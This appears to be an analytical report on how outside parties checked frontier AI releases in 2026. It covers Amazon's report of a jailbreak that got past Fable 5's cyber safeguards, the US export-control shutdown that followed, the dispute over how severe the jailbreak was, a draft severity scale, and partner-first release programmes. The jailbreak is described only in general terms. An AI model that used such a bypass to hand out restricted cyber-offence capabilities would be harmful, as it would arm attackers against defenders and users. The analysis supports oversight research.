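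The 90 minutes would have ended at 2.30 p.m., and Anthropic says that the formal directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began when the directive arrived, which doesn't match the sequence of events in Axios or Fortune. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export law treats giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown for everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so it disabled both models for all customers. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very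 shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI services.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported that the group was made up of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

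In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. If it keeps that promise, officials will be more likely to learn about such a gap before the public depends on the model.

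Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Before the model first went on sale, it had not gone through any step that both sides agree was an approval.

### When Amazon tested the model and whom it told

Amazon appears to have found the jailbreak after 9 June. Herrera and Nolan write that its researchers were testing the "newly released" model that week. Anthropic's list of earlier testers does not name the private organisations, so it does not show whether Amazon was one of them.

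Amazon's engineers may still have had access to Fable 5 before the launch, while preparing to host it. Amazon was an early partner for Mythos, and Anthropic later spoke of "re-enabling" Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon must have been offering the model there before the shutdown. But hosting a model doesn't require anyone to attack its safeguards, so it is not established whether Amazon tested them before the release. An earlier test would matter because Anthropic could have trained its new classifier before launch, with far less disruption to its customers.

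Accounts of why Amazon tested the model also conflict. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. People familiar with Amazon said the subject came up because Jassy happened to be on a call. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks. If officials did ask for the test, Amazon was partly reviewing the model on the government's behalf, which makes the case a less pure example of private screening.

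It is also uncertain whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan say that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic before Jassy's call. Three days before their article, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’*, for the same magazine, that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive, so it had a copy of some report by that evening.

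Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody expected an export control when Anthropic shared the paper with her, which implies that Anthropic had it before the order. Axios, however, reports that she became involved after the shutdown. Accounts also differ on the document's origin. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic that calls it the White House's report.

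None of this shows when Amazon first messaged Anthropic. Amazon probably told Anthropic before the order, but only the Fortune reconstruction indicates that it did so before Jassy spoke to officials. Even if it did, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the Treasury secretary heard about the jailbreak, assuming Amazon found it after the launch on Tuesday.

### The dispute over severity

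David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, published the administration's case on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

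Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing they could not already get from weaker models. It says that many less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

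The tests are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran them and had the most to gain from the result. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each model needed, which matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models can find the same flaws, they were easy to find. Testing whether the technique also gave access to Mythos' rarer abilities would require code with flaws that the weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, while Sacks assumed it did. The government's own tests of Amazon's claims might help settle this,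 but the public accounts don't include the results.

A smaller conflict concerns the exploit code. On 12 June Anthropic described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". According to iClarified (2026), the Journal found no evidence that Amazon had gained access to Fable 5's ability to write working exploits. Anthropic then included the one demonstration in its 30 June account. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers produced through several manual steps. A script that tests a repair by triggering the flaw would also demonstrate the flaw, so Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same output.

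Moussouris is the most useful outside witness because she read the paper, and she believed no other outside expert had. She considered the prompts ordinary defensive requests and the model's answers exactly what defenders need. Anthropic chose her, which limits her independence, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising.

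She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Her first prediction looks too strong, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time. But the classifier also interrupts more legitimate work, which supports her second prediction. After the models returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

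Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and concluded that Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris notes that her colleagues signed without having read the paper, so the letter is better evidence of what they thought of the policy than of how serious the jailbreak was.

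The signatories and Anthropic also reached their shared conclusion from different premises. The letter, as Kahn quotes it, says that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 was safe because its safeguards blocked access to those abilities. Even a complete failure of the safeguards would have mattered little if the signatories are right, but if Anthropic is right, officials had reason to take a reported gap in them seriously until someone had measured it.

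Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that Fable 5 had revealed bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him as saying this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. However, the quoted words are Anthropic's, and safeguards that are very strong overall can still have an important gap.

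On balance, the evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. It does not show that officials were unreasonable to worry on 11 June, before anyone outside the companies had made the comparison with weaker models.

### Whether the report caused the order

The timing suggests that Amazon's report influenced the decision to impose controls. Officials had allowed the launch, but acted within about a day of hearing from Jassy. The Journal's sources said his conversations prompted the decision. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and it did so after Anthropic trained a classifier against the jailbreak.

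But parts of the government wanted export controls before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios reported that the administration had also threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks before the order, because Mythos had reached a foreign company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew that access without needing a threat. Gizmodo, also citing the Post, adds that about 50 organisations had received Mythos beyond the 111 on the list Anthropic had shown officials, which damaged the officials' trust in the company.

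Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that suspicion of a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. His source said the group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan, summarizing the same report, wrote that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, a much more alarming claim that does not appear in Albergotti's article. Anthropic told Albergotti that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak. The officials may have kept a real concern to themselves, or one of them may have offered the explanation afterwards.

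The order's terms and the way access returned give some support to these other explanations, because both fit a worry about who had the underlying model. The order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a weak reason to restrict a model that lacks most of them. The order also singled out foreigners, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. When access returned, selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners on 30 June.

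It isn't conclusive, because the Commerce Department was using an export law and could hardly have written the order any other way. The Journal's sources also said officials thought blocking foreign access was the most direct way to deal with the risk Jassy had described.

The evidence that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced the order is weaker. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks and a White House official denied that this influenced the order. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that in April the two sides had tried to keep the dispute separate from Anthropic's other dealings with the government. No named witness or published document connects the dispute to the order. It may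 have made officials quicker to read Amodei's objections as defiance, since the Journal reported that they had long distrusted Anthropic and that Friday's call with him reinforced that distrust.

Most likely, Amazon's report determined when the government acted, and earlier distrust of Anthropic made the response so broad. A government that trusted Anthropic might have given it a week to train a classifier. Without Amazon's report, the officials who wanted controls would have needed another occasion to impose them. One of the other five companies might have provided it, so the government might have acted even without Jassy.

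### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

The shutdown stopped sales of Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud and threatened the value of Amazon's large stake in Anthropic just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon's warning therefore deserves some extra weight. Coffee's account of auditors implies that an investor in this position would have stayed silent.

Amazon's other interests gave it reasons to report the flaw. Attackers might have used Fable 5 against its cloud customers, some of which are government agencies, and Amazon would already have known of the flaw. Amazon also sells its own and other developers' models, so some customers who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another model on its cloud. Its loss from the shutdown was therefore smaller than Anthropic's, though nobody has shown that it gained overall.

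These interests don't show what Jassy intended. People on Amazon's side say he told Bessent that every developer's models worried him. If that is true, he was not singling out Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether he expected export controls, but that he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations, although Anthropic says Amazon helped review the evidence. The speed of the warning counts slightly in Amazon's favour.

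In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistle-blower rather than a gatekeeper. It warned officials who could close every release channel at once, and none of these accounts describes it refusing to offer Fable 5 on its own cloud before the order. Amazon could only influence the release as a whole, but that influence had a much greater effect than its practical veto over one catalogue could have had.

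Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, as Nolan reported. A developer might likewise give its cloud provider less access, or write a waiting period into the contract, if it expects the provider to report flaws to officials within days.

### The scale for grading jailbreaks

The argument was harder to resolve because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

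Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and convert the total score into a level. The first two questions concern what the attacker gets, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could lead to a real attack. Two of the scores take an attacker's skill into account. The score for capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert in hacking, while the score for ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models the attacker needs to use the technique.

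If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop there and classify the finding as CJS-0, whatever the answers to the other three questions would be. The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding, assuming that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The right-hand column is inferred from the rules and the public descriptions of the jailbreak.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding, if Anthropic is right |
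|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | Probably above zero, since it worked on several programs, but not counted |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | Unclear, since the wording was simple but the scripts took manual work; not counted |
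| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High once the press had described it, but not counted |

The result depends entirely on the first row. If the technique could also have found flaws that no widely available model can find, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. The scale can't be used to decide between Anthropic and Sacks on this point until someone runs the tests on harder code.

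Reviewers may set the final level above the calculated one but never below it. One permitted reason for raising it is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris made a similar point about Amazon's finding, but to argue that the behaviour was harmless. The draft is unclear about whether reviewers could raise the level of a finding whose scoring had stopped at zero.

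Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline moves. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored highly because no other tool could find it, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for judging how much danger one jailbreak adds. But as competing models improve, each developer can cite the others to give the same behaviour a lower score, even while attackers as a group become more capable.

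The administration seemed to have a different test in mind. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government. That test concerns what the underlying model can do if its safeguards fail, whereas the CJS scale measures what a particular failure has delivered. A government using the administration's test could therefore still restrict a model after a CJS-0 finding.

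Anthropic drafted the scale with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and says the government also gave feedback. Anthropic had just lost its best product for more than two weeks over a finding that the draft scale would probably score at zero. The three cloud providers sell Claude and also develop their own models, so all four companies would benefit from a standard under which few jailbreaks justify a recall. The scale's four questions are sensible, but this shared interest is a reason to have people without a product to sell set the baseline and do the scoring.

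The draft scale grades jailbreaks but does not specify whether a partner that finds one should tell the developer or the government first, or how long the developer should have to respond. Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft in late November 2026.

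## Releases to selected partners first

Amazon had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, two months before its researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. It received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software. When Anthropic announced the programme, it did not ask them to attack the model's safeguards. A release to partners can therefore look like an outside check on a model when the partners are using it for another purpose.

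A partner can have up to three roles. A tester tries to make the model fail and tells the developer what it finds. An early beneficiary uses the model for its own purposes before competitors or attackers can. An approver can veto a wider release, whereas a tester can only influence it. Each role needs its own evidence. Being on a list of partners shows only that a company had access. To show that the company was an approver, one would need a contract that required its consent, or evidence that the developer delayed the release until it agreed.

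The roles can also conflict. A partner with early access loses its head start when everyone else gets the model, so it has a commercial reason to want the restricted period to be long.

### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners for the programme, which was announced on 7 April: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic restricted access because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

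The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems, for example by scanning code, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulating attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. It asked partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Under the announced terms, the partners had no say over a wider release, though a private contract could give them one.

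According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. But Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reported that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them.

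The Washington Post's figures, which Gizmodo relayed, add up to about 160 organisations, with 111 on the list shown to officials and roughly 50 missing from it. That is about 40 fewer than Bloomberg's total. The other 40 may be organisations that Anthropic had announced but that had not yet passed its security checks.

After the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the government took over some of the decisions about who got access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick listed them in an annex to his letter and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Export controls still applied to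 every organisation outside the annex.

The 111 organisations and the "more than 100" probably overlap a good deal, since a source told Reuters that many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). The two lists may still differ, because Anthropic drew up the earlier one when the programme already had members abroad, and the government approved only American institutions. Outsiders cannot compare them, since *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement for a lawsuit seeking government records, describes the approved list as non-public.

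On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Partner access, previously a stage before general release, thus became a permanent arrangement for customers who face fewer restrictions than the public.

### What the Glasswing partners found

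Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published first results after 45, in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

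These results come mostly from the partners, and Anthropic gave totals rather than details because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The best-checked figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious enough for that rating. The model was good at finding flaws but worse at judging their severity, which is a reason to discount unchecked totals.

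Some outsiders did test the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and XBOW, a security company, measured how well it exploited websites. These tests gave Anthropic more reason to hold the model back, but Anthropic had already restricted it in April because of what it could do.

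### Whether partners changed a safeguard or a release date

Anthropic never planned to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how fast the company had moved, given that in April it had considered no existing safeguards good enough.

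The change looks even faster in Anthropic's own posts. On 2 June the company wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had developed them either. A week later it released Fable 5 with such safeguards. Staff had been working on them for at least a month, so Anthropic may have finished them that week, or its post may have described their progress more cautiously than the people building them would have.

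Nothing in the timing suggests that Anthropic was waiting for its partners. In April it had said that it would test and improve new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk, so it expected to learn about safeguards from ordinary customers of a weaker model. Partners did influence the programme. Anthropic says that conversations with industry and governments shaped how it expanded Glasswing, but it does not credit a partner's finding with any change to Fable 5's safeguards or launch date before 9 June.

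The one well-documented change came afterwards, when Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique Amazon had reported. Amazon was testing a public model at the time, outside the task Glasswing had set, and it took a government order to make the repair urgent. Partners affected the pace of disclosure more directly. Several volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, but they did not object to the model's release.

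Glasswing partners therefore mainly benefited from early access. Some outside organisations also tested the model's abilities. No public document shows that any partner had to approve a wider release.

### GPT-5.6 and approval "customer by customer"

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies, which the federal government helped choose. The Information reported that Sam Altman had told staff two days earlier that the government had asked for a limited preview. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Quartz (2026), the request came from the White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science policy.

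OpenAI's public description was milder. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list of partners with officials is different from needing their approval for each one. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining an awkward decision to employees who would have to carry it out. His public comments also support it. According to Reuters, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

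The condition seems to have surprised OpenAI, even though the company had shown the model to officials over the previous month and Altman had met White House staff in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to limit the launch to about 20 customers or to approve each one. It is unclear whether officials first proposed the names, which would make Altman's complaint literally true, or had a veto over names that OpenAI proposed.

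None of the accounts of the preview describes the 20 companies being given a task like the one Anthropic gave its partners. The government wanted time to test the model's security itself, and the companies were customers with early access. One way to get the model was through Amazon's Bedrock catalogue. A Bedrock listing ordinarily makes a model available to a very large number of businesses, but Amazon could presumably offer this one only to those that officials had approved.

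OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week and to release the model broadly within weeks. It told Axios that the government supported this plan unless the additional testing raised concerns. A bad result in the government's tests could therefore have delayed the broad release, but an objection from one of the 20 customers would have done so only if OpenAI or the officials chose to act on it. There is no report that any customer objected.

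The arrangement was formally voluntary, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* questioned, with good reason, how voluntary it was. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. Altman told staff that cooperating was the quickest way to a wide release, which a company would say whether it agreed with the request or had little choice.

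*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the blog post in which OpenAI argued against such a process becoming the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but its point about defenders is fair, because those outside the 20 companies also had to wait.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

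For GPT-6 Astra, in September, the restricted period was much shorter and OpenAI again controlled the list of recipients. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers due to follow within days. The number of organisations given early access is not established.

A few days is too short for most partners to test a new model thoroughly, or for OpenAI to retrain it in response. The main safety delays also came earlier, during OpenAI's own testing in August. By the time partners received the model, OpenAI had already announced when others would get it. The partners appear to have benefited from early access, but there is no evidence that the release depended on their approval.

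OpenAI's later decisions fit this reading. Its own researchers raised the concerns that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody has named a partner that raised them. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber as a restricted-access product, available only to customers it had vetted.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Three of the largest developers had now limited the first release of a leading model within six months. Argon provides little evidence on the question of approval, because the restriction alone does not show whether the first users tested the model or could have delayed its wider release.

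| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners | 11 named organisations besides Anthropic, and more than 40 others | About 20 companies, unnamed | Organisations in the Daybreak programme, number not established |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | The US government approved each one | OpenAI |
| Task | Find and repair flaws in their own software | None reported | None reported |
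| Power to object to wider release | None announced | None reported for customers, but government testing could delay it | None reported |
| Restricted period | Nine weeks until a public model of the same class | Weeks, under OpenAI's plan | Days, under OpenAI's plan |
| What the developer published | Totals of flaws found, with examples | The existence of the preview, without customers' names | The order in which customers would get access |
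| Role the evidence supports | Early beneficiaries, with some testers | Early beneficiaries, with the government as tester and approver | Early beneficiaries |

### The defenders' case for a head start

The argument for releasing a model to defenders first is that software already contains flaws that attackers could use the model to find. Mythos Preview found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years, and another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If defenders have the model first, they can repair such flaws before attackers learn where to look. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. In that case, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have wasted time that defenders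 could have used to make repairs.

Giving defenders early access works only if they can find a flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair before attackers have an equivalent tool. Finding flaws has become quick, but repairing them is still slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). If the checked sample is representative, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 such flaws in open-source code, and the 75 patches fixed about 2% of them.

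That figure is low, but it comes from early in the programme. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow. It also thought its count was missing some repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, the company acknowledged adding work to an already overloaded system. The head start is most useful to an organisation that employs people to repair its own code, and much less useful to a volunteer with a long list of reports.

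How much a head start helps depends on its length. A serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a flaw that a partner reported on the first day of Astra's release to partners would usually still have been unpatched when the public got the model. Nine weeks is long enough for many repairs, though not always for users to install them. A restricted release of only a few days needs another justification, such as the chance to catch faults in the service before millions of people use it.

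The argument for releasing to partners first is stronger when the developer gives the public a weaker or more closely guarded model and lets defenders keep the stronger one. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Cyber. The defenders' advantage lasts until a competitor releases an equally capable model or someone bypasses the safeguards on the public one. This is why officials took Amazon's finding so seriously, and why the dispute over what Amazon had unlocked mattered beyond Anthropic.

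RUSI also warns that attention to the most advanced models may distract from basic security. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Better passwords and protection against phishing might stop more attacks than early access to Mythos. Anthropic also recommends multi-factor authentication and thorough record-keeping, because they help even when a patch is late. But these measures would not have removed the flaw in OpenBSD, which is a reason to pursue both basic security and early access.

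### Who gets the head start

Critics object that early access mostly benefits large companies. Of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers or both. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a model that finds flaws faster could help them win customers from smaller competitors without access. Free usage credits added to the partners' advantage.

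The counterargument is that these companies' software runs on many other people's machines. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it also protects small businesses that have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic said that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A developer that chooses partners by the number of people they protect will tend to favour large companies, even if it has no wish to help them.

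That reply applies to flaws in shared software, but not to a hospital with its own software or a security start-up that competes with a partner. Models already on sale can help such organisations to some extent, though they are not the ones that find the hardest flaws. Companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched using reports from Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

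Foreign organisations have a stronger complaint, because a government can cut them off for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The 26 June clearance covered only American institutions, and Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. RUSI argues that such episodes will push countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, including China's. If that happened, more people worldwide would use models that no American developer or cloud provider could withdraw.

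Anthropic had been expanding access abroad. Its June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and it had planned to go further. The government imposed the restriction on foreigners. Semafor reported that officials worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. If their suspicion was right, a developer that picks partners by the importance of their software can overlook who else might get access to the model. But that risk would justify checking each foreign partner, not excluding all of them, as the first clearance did.

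The hardest objection to answer is that when Anthropic decides which companies can scan their software with its best model, it also decides whose customers get protection first. It described its criteria only in general terms and did not name the 150 organisations it added in June, so a rejected company could not check whether Anthropic had treated similar companies alike. Anthropic had named its launch partners in April, which weakens the defence that a published list would tell attackers which organisations were still repairing serious flaws. It also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work, which would at least separate the choice of partners from the sale of the model. Since October, organisations have been able to apply for access without waiting for an invitation, which is a smaller improvement because Anthropic still decides.

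Government selection has so far been no more open. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked". In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy raised the possibility that companies' political donations could affect how the government treats them. It offered no evidence that a donation had bought any company a place on a list, but argued that the public could not rule this out while the criteria stayed secret.

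Officials can defend the process on grounds of speed. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, pointed out that the government had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic in two weeks. Publishing criteria and allowing appeals would probably have taken longer, and every week of delay would have kept the model from defenders. Speed is a reasonable excuse for the first list, which was drawn up in an emergency, but a weaker one for keeping the criteria secret afterwards, particularly as Lutnick kept the power to remove a company at any time. An organisation that has built its security work around Mythos would have reason to stay on good terms with both Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and might hesitate to report a fault in the model if it could lose access by doing so.

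## Investors, underwriters and philanthropic funders

Venture funds, pension funds, banks and foundations often supply only money, so unlike partners they have to ask for access to examine a model before its release. There is little public evidence that they ask. Their documented influence has mostly concerned who runs a developer and how it deals with the government.

### What investors say they check

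Before investing, a fund normally carries out due diligence, an investigation of the company's finances, contracts, managers and legal risks. A scorecard that the investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) drew up before Anthropic's share sale gives some idea of what matters to investors. PitchBook gave the company 8.0 for governance and expected its S-1, the registration statement for the sale, to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on whether the founders would have control and whether the trust that appoints directors would keep its status. PitchBook also wanted a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. These questions affect the value of the shares, but they can be answered without testing Claude.

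Some investors have also promised to consider safety. In November 2023 the US non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments that dozens of venture capital firms signed. The firms agreed to encourage start-ups to forecast the risks of their AI products, test the products and be open about how they work. The commitments cover AI start-ups in general. They give investors no right to see an unreleased model and set no level of risk at which a firm should withhold funding.

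Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations of companies on AI in August 2023. It wants boards to understand and oversee AI, and companies to manage the risks and explain how they use AI. The fund can raise these points with the boards of Microsoft and Alphabet and vote its shares accordingly. But its policy applies to any company that develops or uses AI, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, and does not provide for the fund to review frontier models.

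No public survey appears to ask investors in frontier developers whether they had access to a model before its release, who tested it, and whether a bad result could have stopped a payment. These questions would be more useful than asking whether a fund "considers AI risk", because a fund could answer yes to that after reading a company's policy.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in the frontier developer Anthropic, one of whom had since sold. She asked about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, not about due diligence. Six interviews can't represent Anthropic's roughly 270 other investors. Some of the six had invested through special-purpose vehicles, which pool several people's money to buy a stake, so they didn't hold shares in the company directly.

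One of the six investors in Mathews's account remembered a dinner during Anthropic's 2023 fundraising at which Dario Amodei became visibly distressed while talking about AI's dangers. This impressed the investor, who believed that language models would succeed only if people could trust them. The investor was judging Amodei's sincerity, which is reasonable to consider before investing but is little evidence of whether a particular model is safe. Mathews does not report that any of the six had tested a model.

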